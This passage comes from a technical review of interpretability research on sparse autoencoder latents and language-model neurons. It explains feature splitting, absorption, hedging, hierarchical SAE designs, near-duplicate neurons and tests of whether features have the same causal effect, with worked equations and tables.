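| Drinks, particularly wine and coffee | 0.48 | 3.38 (coffee-related experiences) |
| Coffee and related terms | 2.02 | 2.02 (same latent) |
| Coffee and coffee-related experiences | 0.86 | 1.81 (cafés and coffee culture) |
| Cafés and coffee culture | 4.18 | 4.18 (same latent) |
| Coffee and its cultural significance | 1.09 | 4.16 (coffee and related terms) |

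If the labels described real differences, each of the five latents should have scored highest on the terms matching its own label, but only two did. The researchers suggest that the five belong to one cluster of meaning that the SAE has split.

That is a reasonable reading, but the result doesn't show that the latents are interchangeable. On the terms for wine and coffee, the latent for coffee's cultural significance scored 0, while the one for coffee-related experiences scored 3.38. The terms also came from the labels, so the test could show that the labels were wrong without showing that the latents were duplicates.

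In further tests, the wine-and-coffee latent fired mainly on tokens after "cup of" or "drank", including in "cup of poison", and didn't fire on the word "coffee" by itself. Testing it on a list of isolated terms was therefore bound to underestimate how much it fires. Merging all five latents into "coffee" would create a unit that also responds to "cup of poison".

### Absorption

Chanin and colleagues demonstrated absorption on artificial data with known features. They created four features with perpendicular directions and trained an SAE with four latents. One feature, the parent, was active on 25 per cent of inputs, and each of the others on 5 per cent. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four.

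They then made one of the rarer features a child of the parent, so that it still occurred on 5 per cent of inputs but only when the parent did. "Short" and "starts with S" are related in this way, because the word "short" starts with S. The parent's latent no longer fired when the child was present, and the child's latent added both features' directions to the reconstruction.

| Input | Share of inputs | Active latents without absorption | Active latents with absorption |
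|---|---|---|---|
| Parent alone | 20% | Parent's latent | Parent's latent |
| Parent and child | 5% | Both | Child's latent |
| Neither | 75% | Neither | Neither |
| Average number active | | 0.30 | 0.25 |

The reconstruction is perfect in both cases. The SAE's loss therefore favours absorption, because it penalises active latents.

Training changes an SAE in small steps, so it also matters whether the loss falls all the way from one solution to the other. Chanin and colleagues proved that it does. Let *f*₁ be the parent's direction, *f*₂ the child's, and *δ* the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1:

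| | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's latent | *f*₁ − *δf*₂ | *f*₁ |
| Child's latent | *f*₂ | *f*₂ + *δf*₁ |

On an input that contains both features, the parent's latent has activation 1 − *δ* and the child's has activation 1. Their contributions add up to the right answer for every value of *δ*:

$$(1-\delta)f_1+(f_2+\delta f_1)=f_1+f_2$$

If *p*₁₀ is the probability of the parent alone and *p*₁₁ the probability of both, the average sparsity penalty, before multiplication by λ, is:

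$$p_{10}+p_{11}(2-\delta)$$

The penalty falls steadily from 0.30 to 0.25 as *δ* rises from 0 to 1. The proof allows the child's decoder direction to become longer. If all decoder directions must have length 1, the child's latent has to fire at 1.41 instead of 1, and the penalty falls only to about 0.27, which is still lower than without absorption.

A co-firing test misses the relationship between parent and child features when absorption is complete. In this example, the features have a phi coefficient of 0.40, but their latents never fire together, so the latents' phi is −0.11. The latents' decoder directions still have a cosine similarity of 0.71, because the child latent's direction includes the parent feature's direction.

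Absorption can also be partial. When Chanin and colleagues let the parent's strength vary, its latent still fired alongside the child's, but at about 0.22 instead of 1, and it stopped firing when the parent's strength fell to 0.75. A researcher who ignored weak activations would have recorded no co-firing. Partial absorption also occurred when 5 per cent of the child's appearances came without the parent. Capping the number of active latents does not prevent absorption either. An SAE with such a cap and no sparsity penalty also absorbed the parent, since each latent it saves can be used to reconstruct something else.

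### Absorption in real language models

First letters are a convenient test for real models because anyone can check the right answer. Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2b prompts with completed examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word whose first letter the model had to supply. For each letter, they also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier based on the single direction in the model's activations that best separates tokens starting with that letter from all others.

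In a dictionary of about 16,000 latents for layer 3, latent 6510 looked like a clear "starts with S" latent, with an F1 of 0.81. It fired on most tokens starting with S but not on "short", where latent 1085, which responds to variants of that word, fired instead. Latent 1085's decoder direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction.

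An ablation showed that the model used this contribution. Chanin and colleagues measured the logit of the correct letter minus the average logit of the other letters. Ablating latent 1085 on "short" lowered this difference by more than 6, while ablating any other latent changed it by well under 0.5. After they removed the S direction from latent 1085, ablating it no longer had a significant effect, so the rest of the latent's direction mattered little for this task.

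To measure how common such cases are, they looked for tokens that the probe classified correctly but on which all the main latents for the letter were inactive. They counted a token as absorption if one other latent pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction and its ablation effect exceeded the next largest by at least 1. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents per token, and its frequency varied widely between letters.

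These criteria probably miss many cases, since they exclude partial absorption and absorption by several latents. They also work only up to layer 17 of Gemma-2-2b. In later layers, the model has already copied the letter to the position where it answers, so ablating a latent on the original word has little effect.

The boundary between absorption and splitting is partly a matter of convention. Suppose the main latent for a letter finds 90 per cent of that letter's tokens with no false positives. A second latent that raises recall to 95 per cent increases F1 by 0.027, which is too little to count as a split. If it raises recall to 97 per cent, F1 rises by 0.037 and the two latents count as a split. The same kind of gap can therefore count as harmless splitting or harmful absorption, depending on how many tokens fall into it.

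Karvonen and colleagues adapted the measure for SAEBench so that it includes partial and shared absorption and works at every layer. For a token that the probe classifies correctly, they calculate how much each active latent contributes to the probe's direction *p*. The contribution of latent *i* is its activation *aᵢ* times the dot product of its unit decoder direction *dᵢ* with *p*. The score is the share that comes from latents other than the main ones:

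$$\text{absorption}=\frac{\sum_{i\in\text{other}}a_i\,d_i\cdot p}{\sum_{i\in\text{other}}a_i\,d_i\cdot p+\sum_{i\in\text{main}}a_i\,d_i\cdot p}$$

If the main latents contribute 3 and the others contribute 1, the score is 0.25. If the main latents are inactive, as on "short", the score is 1. If the main latents account for all of the model's activation in the probe's direction, the score is 0. SAEBench averages these scores over all tokens that the probe classifies correctly.

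With SAEBench's settings, any other latent with a positive contribution counts toward the absorption score, however small the contribution. Superposition gives many unrelated directions some overlap, so part of the score may be unrelated to absorption. The score is therefore better suited to comparing SAEs than to estimating how much of a concept is missing. Karvonen and colleagues compared seven SAE designs with dictionaries of about 4,000 to 65,000 latents. Absorption became clearly worse with dictionary size in every design except the Matryoshka SAE, where it worsened only slightly.

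### Hedging

Absorption grows with dictionary size, but shrinking the dictionary creates the opposite problem. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that a dictionary with too few latents for all the features can reduce its reconstruction error by mixing features together.

Their simplest experiment used the same kind of parent and child as before. The parent was present on 25 per cent of inputs, and the child on a fifth of those. This time the SAE had only one latent. Ideally the latent would represent only the parent, but the child's direction appeared in both its encoder and its decoder, at about a quarter of the parent's weight.

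A simplified version of the SAE, with no offsets and one shared direction for encoding and decoding, shows why. Let *θ* be the angle by which this direction tilts from the parent towards the child. The average squared error is:

$$E(\theta)=p_{10}\sin^2\theta+p_{11}(1-\sin 2\theta)$$

With no tilt, the latent reconstructs the parent perfectly and misses the child whenever it appears, for an average error of 0.05. A small tilt does slight damage on the 20 per cent of inputs that have only the parent, where the added error is proportional to *θ*². On the 5 per cent that have both, the error falls in proportion to *θ* itself, which is a much larger change when *θ* is small. Some tilt therefore always reduces the total. The best angle satisfies:

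$$\tan 2\theta=\frac{2p_{11}}{p_{10}}$$

For these probabilities, the angle is about 13 degrees and the error falls to 0.038. At that angle, the child's weight is 0.24 times the parent's, which agrees with the ratio of one quarter that Chanin and colleagues found by training.

A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't stop the parent's latent from mixing in the child. The child appears only when that latent is already firing, so mixing it in doesn't make the latent fire more often.

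Hedging also occurs between features that are merely correlated. When the second feature was twice as likely to be active with the first active as with it inactive, the latent mixed in some of the second feature, though a strong enough sparsity penalty prevented this. When the second feature was half as likely to be active with the first active, the latent mixed in a *negative* amount of it, and the penalty made no difference. In both cases, the SAE learned the features correctly when it had a latent for each.

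Chanin and colleagues measured hedging in language models indirectly, because nobody knows the models' true features. They trained an SAE, added 64 latents and trained it further. If an old latent had been mixing in a feature that now had its own latent, the old latent's decoder direction should move away from that feature. They measured how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones, and subtracted the movement along 64 random directions. As a control, they gave the original SAE the same further training without the extra latents. They used decoder directions because absorption would leave the parent latent's decoder direction unchanged.

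SAEs for Gemma-2-2b showed some hedging at every size tested, from 128 to 65,536 latents. Hedging was highest in SAEs with about 4,000 latents or fewer. Some of the decline with size may come from the measure itself, which adds 64 latents to each SAE. This enlarges the smallest SAE by half and the largest by about 0.1 per cent.

Chanin and colleagues added a single latent to a dictionary of 8,192, and it came to fire on links to CSS files, which control the appearance of web pages. Among the existing latents, the one that lost the largest component along the new latent's direction was for "rel", an HTML attribute that often appears in such links but also has other uses. Before the addition, an analyst would have seen only a "rel" latent, with part of the CSS concept mixed in.

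### What this means for merging

*Feature Hedging* contrasts its subject with absorption on several points, which the table below applies to a parent and child:

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Pressure for few active latents | Reconstruction error |
| Relation between features | One implies the other, or nearly does | Any correlation, positive or negative |
| Available latents | One for each feature | Too few for all features |
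| Effect of a larger dictionary | More absorption | Less hedging |
| Parent latent's encoder | Parent minus child | Parent plus some of the child |
| Parent latent's decoder | Parent | Parent plus some of the child |

When a concept splits cleanly, the analyst can regroup the latents. For example, a latent for lowercase "l" and a latent for capital "L" together identify the tokens that start with that letter, and neither fires on other tokens.

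Absorption requires more care because it can hide the relationship between two concepts. In the earlier customer-service example, latent A fired on 200 apologies and latent C fired on 20 of them, all for late deliveries. With complete absorption, A would fire on only the other 180 tokens and never together with C. The two latents would then look unrelated on every co-firing measure, and an alarm attached to A would miss all the apologies for late deliveries.

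Adding C to the alarm fixes that, but merging A and C for steering would be a mistake. C also writes a direction for late deliveries, so a model steered with the merged unit might start mentioning parcels. To restore the parent concept, "apology", the analyst needs to treat C's firing as a case of apology but count only the part of C's direction that concerns apologies. Chanin and colleagues made the same separation when they removed the S direction from the latent for "short".

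Hedging calls for separating concepts instead of merging latents, because the SAE has already put parts of different concepts into one latent. It is also easier to overlook, since there may be no second latent to prompt a comparison. To check for hedging, an analyst can train a larger dictionary and see whether the latent changes, or test the latent on text where the suspected concepts occur separately.

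Comparing a latent's encoder and decoder directions can help distinguish absorption from hedging. Absorption makes the two directions differ, while hedging changes both in the same way. Chanin and colleagues suggest using this difference to find absorption, but note that it can have other causes. Checking the latent against labelled examples is more direct, but works only if someone has already named the concept.

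### Training a hierarchy

Instead of repairing the dictionary afterwards, researchers can train it to keep general latents. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a design named after nested Russian dolls. The first few latents form a small dictionary, which sits inside a larger one, and so on up to the full size. Each dictionary must reconstruct the input using only its own latents. If *M* is the set of sizes, *x̂ₘ* the reconstruction from the first *m* latents and *Sₘ* their sparsity penalty, the main part of the loss is:

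$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{m\in M}\left(\lVert x-\hat{x}_m\rVert_2^2+\lambda S_m\right)$$

This penalizes absorption. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains the latent for "starts with S" but not the one for "short". If the S latent doesn't activate on "short", nothing else in that dictionary is likely to supply the S direction, so the dictionary's reconstruction error rises. In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs had the least absorption of the seven designs at the usual numbers of active latents, though their reconstructions were slightly less accurate.

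The inner dictionaries are small, however, so they are prone to hedging. Chanin and colleagues conclude that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging. Because hedging adds some of the child to the parent's encoder and absorption subtracts some, they gave each dictionary's loss an adjustable weight so that the two effects might cancel. On artificial data with one parent and three children, an inner weight of 0.25 gave almost perfect latents.

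On Gemma-2-2b, Chanin and colleagues used five nested dictionaries of 128 to 32,768 latents and gave each one 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one, so the smallest had a weight of about 0.32. The resulting SAE beat both standard and ordinary Matryoshka SAEs on several measures, including feature splitting and how well a few latents could identify a concept, while absorption remained low. Scores on one measure of how well an SAE separates concepts were better with larger weights, but scores on a closely related measure were not, and they could not explain the difference. They also show that a single weight cannot always balance every parent and child in a dictionary, because the best weight varies between families of features.

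Matryoshka SAEs can still contain redundant latents, and their latents can differ between training runs. In *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) looked for a more stable set by repeatedly training a dictionary of about 65,000 latents. After each run, they estimated how much the general latents affected the language model's next-token predictions. They kept the smallest set that accounted for 90 per cent of the total effect, then restarted training with that set's encoder directions fixed. After seven cycles, 197 latents were in both of the last two sets.

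New SAEs built around these 197 features scored better on several SAEBench measures. Each run inherited the chosen encoder directions, so their persistence shows that they remained useful, but not that independent runs would have found them.

A Matryoshka SAE also doesn't specify which latent is the parent of which. Researchers have usually treated one latent as the parent of another if it is active whenever the other is. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) show in *Tree SAE* how this can fail. In one dictionary, a latent for expressions of time, such as "weekdays" and "morning", was active whenever any of three narrower latents fired. Two of these were for particular kinds of time expression, but the third fired on words such as "Republican" and "Democrat", where the time latent was only weakly active. Another latent had no clear meaning but fired on 20 per cent of all tokens, so it looked like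 the parent of most others.

Cao and colleagues therefore add a condition on directions. They train a linear probe to detect the tokens on which the child fires, and use the probe's direction *d*\* as an estimate of the child's concept. If *d_c* and *d_p* are the decoder directions of the child and the proposed parent, the score is the smaller of two similarities:

$$S=\min(d^{*}\cdot d_c,\;d^{*}\cdot d_p)$$

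The score is high only if both latents help to reconstruct the concept. It was high for the two kinds of time expression and much lower for the political latent.

Their Tree SAE builds such pairs into the dictionary. Each latent below the top level has an assigned parent and can fire only when that parent fires, which rules out complete absorption between the two. Each level must also reconstruct the input together with the levels above it, which encourages parents and children to write compatible directions. On GPT-2 Small, with about 24,000 latents, Tree SAEs did about as well as Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and splitting, and they contained many more pairs that met both conditions. However, some assigned pairs still failed the direction condition, and many latents were dead.

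Children of the same parent fired together less than 3 per cent of the time, which Cao and colleagues take as a sign that the children represent different things. This is weak evidence, because the parts of a split concept also tend to fire separately. The top level of the tree must also reconstruct the input on its own, so it is prone to hedging for the same reason as the smallest Matryoshka dictionary.

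A tree also allows each latent only one immediate parent, but a concept can belong to several unrelated categories. For example, "short" is both a word that starts with S and an adjective of size. If the latent for "short" is a child of "adjectives of size", the rule that a child can fire only when its parent is active doesn't ensure that the "starts with S" latent fires on "short".

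## Why do networks contain near-duplicate neurons?

Splitting, absorption and hedging come from the way researchers train SAEs, so a better SAE might reduce them. But neurons are part of the language model, so if several of them carry one concept, the model's training produced the duplication and changing the SAE won't remove it.

Most neurons belong to MLP blocks, the parts of a network that process each token separately. A neuron's input weights determine when it fires. Its output weights form a fixed vector, and the neuron adds its activation times that vector to the model's state. Two neurons in the same layer are exact duplicates if they have the same input weights and their output vectors point in the same direction.

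### Early evidence

Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, looked for redundant neurons in the language models BERT and XLNet. They recorded activations on about 44,000 tokens, computed the correlation *r* between every pair of neurons, and clustered the neurons using the distance 1 − |*r*|. They then kept one randomly chosen neuron per cluster and trained classifiers on these neurons for eleven language tasks, such as labelling parts of speech. Average accuracy did not fall even when they discarded 85 per cent of BERT's neurons and 92 per cent of XLNet's.

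This doesn't mean that 85 per cent of BERT's neurons are copies. The clustering cutoff was a distance of 0.7, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.3, or 9 per cent shared variance. Presumably the classifiers could work without the variance that was not shared. Dalvi and colleagues also removed neurons only from the classifiers' inputs, so BERT itself always ran with all its neurons.

Their "neurons" were also the 768 entries in each layer's output, not the hidden units of MLP blocks. Each layer builds on the output of the one before, so the same entry in neighbouring layers will tend to correlate even if no two hidden units are alike. At a stricter cutoff, about 95 per cent of clusters contained only neurons from a single layer or from adjacent layers.

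Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, studied hidden units directly. They wanted to know which neurons recur when training starts from different random weights, so they compared five versions of GPT-2 on 100 million tokens. For each neuron *i* in one version, they found its highest correlation with any neuron *j* in another version *m*. They subtracted the highest correlation obtained after randomly mixing *m*'s neurons, then averaged over the other four versions:

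$$\varrho_i=\frac14\sum_m\left(\max_j\rho_{i,j}^{m}-\max_j\bar\rho_{i,j}^{m}\right)$$

The subtraction matters because the best match among thousands of candidates can be fairly close by chance. Gurnee and colleagues called neurons that scored above 0.5 universal. These made up 1.3 per cent of neurons in GPT-2 Medium (1,253 of 98,304) and 4.2 per cent in GPT-2 Small.

Many universal neurons had near-duplicates within the same model. Several neurons might fire on the same word, or on tokens starting with the same letter. In the largest group, 105 neurons fired on the token that marks the start of a text. Gurnee and colleagues found this surprising, because a network could apparently save capacity by using one neuron with larger output weights.

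### Does training reward a second copy?

One explanation the paper considers is weight decay, a training rule that penalises the sum of the squared weights. It might encourage a network to spread a computation over several neurons. We can test this with a short calculation of our own.

Let *a* be the size of a neuron's input weights and *c* the size of its output weights, so that the neuron costs *a*² + *c*². Two copies with the same input weights and half the output weights have the same combined effect, and they cost:

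$$2\left(a^2+\frac{c^2}{4}\right)=2a^2+\frac{c^2}{2}$$

This gives a smaller penalty than one neuron only if *c*² > 2*a*². If *a* = 1 and *c* = 2, for example, the penalty is 5 for one neuron and 4 for two, so duplication seems to help.

But the network has another way to save. Doubling the input weights and offset of a ReLU neuron doubles its activation, so halving the output weights at the same time leaves its effect unchanged. More generally, the network can multiply *a* by any positive number *s* and divide *c* by it. The cheapest choice is:

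$$\min_s\left(s^2a^2+\frac{c^2}{s^2}\right)=2ac$$

In the example, a single neuron with both weights equal to √2 has a weight-decay penalty of 4, the same as the two copies combined. Rescaling the copies cannot lower their total penalty, because each supplies half the effect and so has a penalty of at least *ac*, which makes the total at least 2*ac*. In a ReLU network, weight decay alone therefore favors neither duplicating a neuron nor merging duplicates that arise in some other way, because two neurons, each with weights *a*/√2 and *c*/√2, have the same total penalty as one with weights *a* and *c*.

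GPT-2 uses GeLU, a smoothed version of ReLU, so the equality holds only approximately. Rescaling the input weights changes how gradually a GeLU neuron switches on, and if a gradual onset is useful, two copies could have a slight advantage over one. The difference should be small for universal neurons because their inputs are usually well below the firing threshold and occasionally far above it, and GeLU and ReLU nearly coincide in both ranges.

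Dropout is a less likely cause. It sets random values to zero during training, which can favour duplicate neurons as backups. If it zeroed each neuron 10 per cent of the time, two copies would both be missing only 1 per cent of the time. But Gurnee and colleagues point out that their models applied dropout to the output of the MLP block, after the neurons' contributions had been added together. Two copies that write in the same direction would lose the same entries, so the second gives no protection.

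Some duplicates could be left over from an earlier stage of training. Weight decay wouldn't merge them while they remained useful, but it would gradually shrink a neuron that no longer helped. Universal neurons are less likely to be useless remnants because they tend to have large weights, and many of the neurons with the largest weights fire on the start-of-text token.

Near-duplicates might also improve accuracy, in the way that averaging several thermometers gives a better reading than using one. If *n* neurons each estimate the same thing with error variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is:

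$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

Averaging two neurons whose errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.5 reduces the error variance by a quarter. Exact copies have ρ = 1, so averaging them doesn't reduce it. The averaging explanation therefore predicts neurons that are similar but not identical. When Gurnee and colleagues compared weights, they found very few exact duplicates. They also found several late-layer neurons that raise or lower the probability of year tokens such as "1970", which they took as evidence of averaging. A direct test would measure each neuron's errors on labelled text and check whether they differ.

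### Agreement on common inputs

The neurons may instead respond alike to common inputs but respond to different rare ones, in which case they aren't duplicates. The weight comparison fits this explanation equally well.

A correlation over ordinary text can easily hide such differences. Suppose two neurons both fire on the same million tokens out of 100 million, and each also fires on 10,000 tokens where the other is silent. Their phi coefficient is 0.99, and it would be the same even if one neuron's extra tokens were all about chemical weapons and the other's were all about gardening.

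The start-of-text neurons are an extreme case. In GPT-2, the model's state at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. Nothing comes before the start-of-text token, so the state there is identical in every document. The 105 neurons therefore activate together on a single input, repeated many times. If their activations there are large, this input can also dominate the correlation. Suppose it makes up one token in 1,000, and two neurons each have activation 50 on it. Suppose also that their activations on all other tokens are unrelated, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5. Their correlation is still about 0.91.

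Gurnee and colleagues found differences between some apparent duplicates. Neurons for the same word sometimes responded differently depending on whether the word stood alone, began a longer word or appeared in the middle of one.

To look for rare differences, a researcher can sort tokens by the gap between the two neurons' activations and read those with the largest gaps, since a random sample of tokens on which either neuron fires would mostly show them agreeing. If the neurons are in the same layer, the researcher can also compare their input weights and biases. If these are identical, the neurons will agree on every possible input. Neurons with different weights may still agree in practice, because the model may never produce the states where the difference would matter.

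Even a very large body of text may lack the relevant cases, but a researcher can write them. In Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, AI agents described neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model. A second model then used the descriptions to write passages that made the neurons fire more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of text. A good test of two supposed duplicates would be to measure how strongly each neuron fires on passages written for the other. The passages would also need to target rare responses, which a description of a neuron's main role may omit. For instance, one neuron for Colorado also has a rare "tornado" mode.

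Neurons can also have similar output weights without being duplicates. *Darkness Visible* (2026) describes six neurons as aligned but not redundant. Their output directions have pairwise cosine similarities of 0.52 to 0.73, but one fires especially on words such as "and" and "but" in the middle of a clause, while another fires on lists and ordinal numbers. Co-firing can't show whether these neurons are redundant, because each fires on more than 80 per cent of tokens.

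### How interpretable are single neurons?

Two neurons are easier to compare if each has a recognisable function. Barez and colleagues still present the standard view that single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, but other work from 2026 challenges it.

In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the classic examples of superposition. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90 per cent of poles had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. The percentages depend on how many weak activations one includes and what one counts as "one thing".

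This estimate is of how many jobs each neuron does, not how many neurons share a job. But Cammarata's account of how neurons develop suggests how near-duplicates could diverge. In that account, a neuron's role expands in small steps to related inputs. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Two neurons with the same main job could expand in different directions, and would then agree on common inputs and differ on rare ones.

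In the companion paper, Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons had either a single role or one role that accounted for nearly all their effect. Zeroing the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations among the neurons they studied raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply by the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026), tested 23 open models at the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss. As models in the Gemma 3 family grew, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Larger models might be using more concepts per token or more neurons per concept, and the count cannot distinguish the two.

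In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026), Shone and Dunlap of Anthropic examined both what makes neurons fire and what they add to a model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. In *Part 2*, they report that neurons usually detected harmful text better than keyword search, though less well than trained classifiers.

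In those experiments, researchers usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. The neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. They may duplicate one another, or each may supply a different part of the answer.

Arora and colleagues found a similar mixture when they traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They identified 257 influential neurons and sorted 23 of them into six groups by role. The "capital" group includes one neuron specific to English, one that responds in several languages and one for Washington, D.C. Neurons with the same role can therefore fire under different conditions. They are also not necessarily interchangeable, since changing the strength of just one of the four "say a capital" neurons could switch the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions.

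### Removing neurons one at a time and together

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence of redundancy. The researchers ran ten million prompts through Llama-3.1-8B, estimated which neurons influenced each prediction, and grouped neurons that were influential on the same prompts more often than chance would predict. One group of six neurons, each in a different layer, promotes words starting with a vowel after "an".

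The researchers removed every combination of the six neurons on 100 prompts where the group as a whole mattered. They had already switched off all other neurons in those six layers, except four that are influential on most kinds of text. They measured the damage by KL divergence, which is zero when the model's next-token probabilities are unchanged and grows as they move away from the original.

| Neurons removed | Mean KL divergence |
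|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| Any one | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| Those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| All except the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| All six | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 produces most of the group's effect when it is the only one left, yet removing it from the full group does almost no damage. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting. As with the two apology latents, an analyst who ablated the neurons one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered.

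The name "voting" fits because the pattern can arise without any neuron acting as a backup that switches on when another fails. Suppose each of six neurons adds 1.5 to the logit of a word that begins with a vowel, and that without them this logit would be 4 below that of its only rival. The word has a probability of 99 per cent with all six neurons, 97 per cent with five, and 2 per cent with none. Every neuron adds the same amount to the logit, but removing one barely changes the probability because it is already close to its maximum.

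The neurons in a group cannot always replace one another. In a group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron in layer 23 raised the KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37, even though the group's other neurons were influential on the same prompts.

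## Do the two features have the same effect on the model?

Because firing patterns don't show how a feature affects the model's output, a researcher changes each feature separately, records how the logits change, and compares the results.

Suppose feature *j* is active in context *c*, meaning a particular prompt and position. The researcher runs the model with and without the feature and subtracts:

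$$\Delta_j^{(c)}=\text{logits without } j-\text{logits with } j$$

The result is a vector with one entry for every token in the vocabulary. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) uses the SAE's reconstruction in both runs, so that the reconstruction error does not count as part of the feature's effect. The cosine similarity of two such vectors measures whether the two features push the output in the same direction.

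Here is an invented example with a vocabulary of three tokens:

| Feature removed | Change for "sorry" | Change for "thanks" | Change for "refund" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | +1 | +1 |
| B | −1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| C | −2 | −1 | +3 |

A and B have a cosine similarity of 1, although A's effect is twice as large. A and C lower the logit for "sorry" by the same amount, but their cosine similarity is only 0.65. A researcher who looked only at "sorry" would match A with C. Each row here averages zero. In real data, the researcher should first subtract each row's average change, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

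The researcher repeats the comparison in many contexts, since one is not enough. Ablating a feature has an effect only where the feature is active. If A and B seldom fire together, the researcher can ablate each on the tokens where it fires, or add each one's direction to the model's state in the same set of contexts. Even if the effects match perfectly, they could pass through different intermediate steps, which researchers study with attribution profiles.

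### Decoder similarity as a stand-in

A large dictionary has far too many pairs to test this way, so researchers often compare decoder directions, which requires only the SAE's weights. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) gives two reasons for this choice: it takes little compute, and the decoder direction captures a latent's effect on the reconstruction.

Two latents with identical decoder directions are interchangeable to later layers, but latents with merely similar directions may not be. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.7, each shares only 49 per cent of its squared length with the other, and later layers might respond mainly to the rest. Two latents could also look alike because they share a component that has little effect. Latents can have such a component along the direction defined by *massive activations*, which are a few extremely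 large values in a model's internal state. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, in nine models, removing only the part of each latent's contribution at right angles to that direction produced between 71 and 107 per cent of the effect of removing the whole contribution.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) also describes latents whose decoder direction matches a concept but which are almost never active, because the encoder almost never selects them over other latents. Across two SAEs, this geometric match had a correlation of 0.66 with how specifically ablation affected the concept, accounting for 43 per cent of the variance.

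Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, tested how well decoder similarity predicts which later latents a latent influences. In Pythia-160M, a small open model, they looked for cases where an earlier latent and a latent in the next MLP block's output together predicted a third latent just after that block. They ablated the MLP latent and called the effect strong if the third latent changed by at least two standard deviations. When the MLP latent and the third latent had a decoder cosine of at least 0.7, 70 per cent of the effects were strong, compared with 14.5 per cent overall. But in 88 per cent of the 38,125 strong cases, neither source latent had a cosine that high with the third. In a partial check on the larger Gemma-3-4B, this was true of 54 per cent of strong cases.

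High decoder similarity is fairly good evidence of a causal link, but low similarity is poor evidence against one. Droste and colleagues compared latents with their targets, not with other latents that might play the same role. Still, their result suggests that searching by decoder direction will miss some pairs with the same effect, a possibility that also matters for refusal.

Encoder similarity is a worse proxy for whether two latents have the same effect, because it compares when they fire instead of what they write. Two latents with the same encoder could fire on the same tokens while one wrote "apology" and the other "refund". *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) adds that training already discourages such pairs, because merging them lowers the sparsity penalty. The loss does not directly discourage two latents with different encoders from writing the same direction.

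They also argue that encoder directions cannot reliably carry meaning, because these directions must be nearly perpendicular to the average activation to keep latents from firing on almost everything. This argument is weaker, because their own measurements show decoder directions at about the same angle to the average activation. The median angles are 90 to 94 degrees for decoders and 88 to 93 degrees for encoders.

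### Feature sharding

Zhang and Wang examined more than 600 SAEs of seven designs, trained on models such as GPT-2 Small, Pythia and Gemma. They called two latents redundant if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They also ranked latents by *dominance*, a latent's share of the total activation on a token, averaged over tokens. Dominant latents matter most to an analyst because they make up the largest part of an SAE's description of an input.

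The most dominant latents also had the most near-duplicates. Among latents that fired at least once, the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners per latent as the overall average in the median SAE. The ratio was above 1 in 71.5 per cent of SAEs. Redundant pairs in this quarter had less similar encoders than other redundant pairs, with an average cosine of 0.43 compared with 0.66.

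This led Zhang and Wang to describe *feature sharding*, in which several latents write nearly the same direction but fire in different contexts. For example, a dictionary might have one latent for colour in sentences about women and another for colour at the start of a sentence. Only one of them fires at a time, so the reconstruction and the number of active latents are the same as with a single colour latent. Training methods that penalise dead latents may even encourage these extra latents. An analyst would then attribute the model's behaviour to a narrow context when the model was using colour in general.

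To see how often near-duplicates fire apart, Zhang and Wang compared pairs with similar decoder directions to pairs with dissimilar ones, matched for how often the latents fired:

| Where the two latents fire | Decoder cosine at least 0.7 | Decoder cosine below 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Largely separate tokens | 21.6% | 80.0% |
| One mostly within the other's tokens | 16.1% | 1.2% |
| Nearly the same tokens | 27.4% | 2.1% |
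| Partial overlap | 34.9% | 16.7% |

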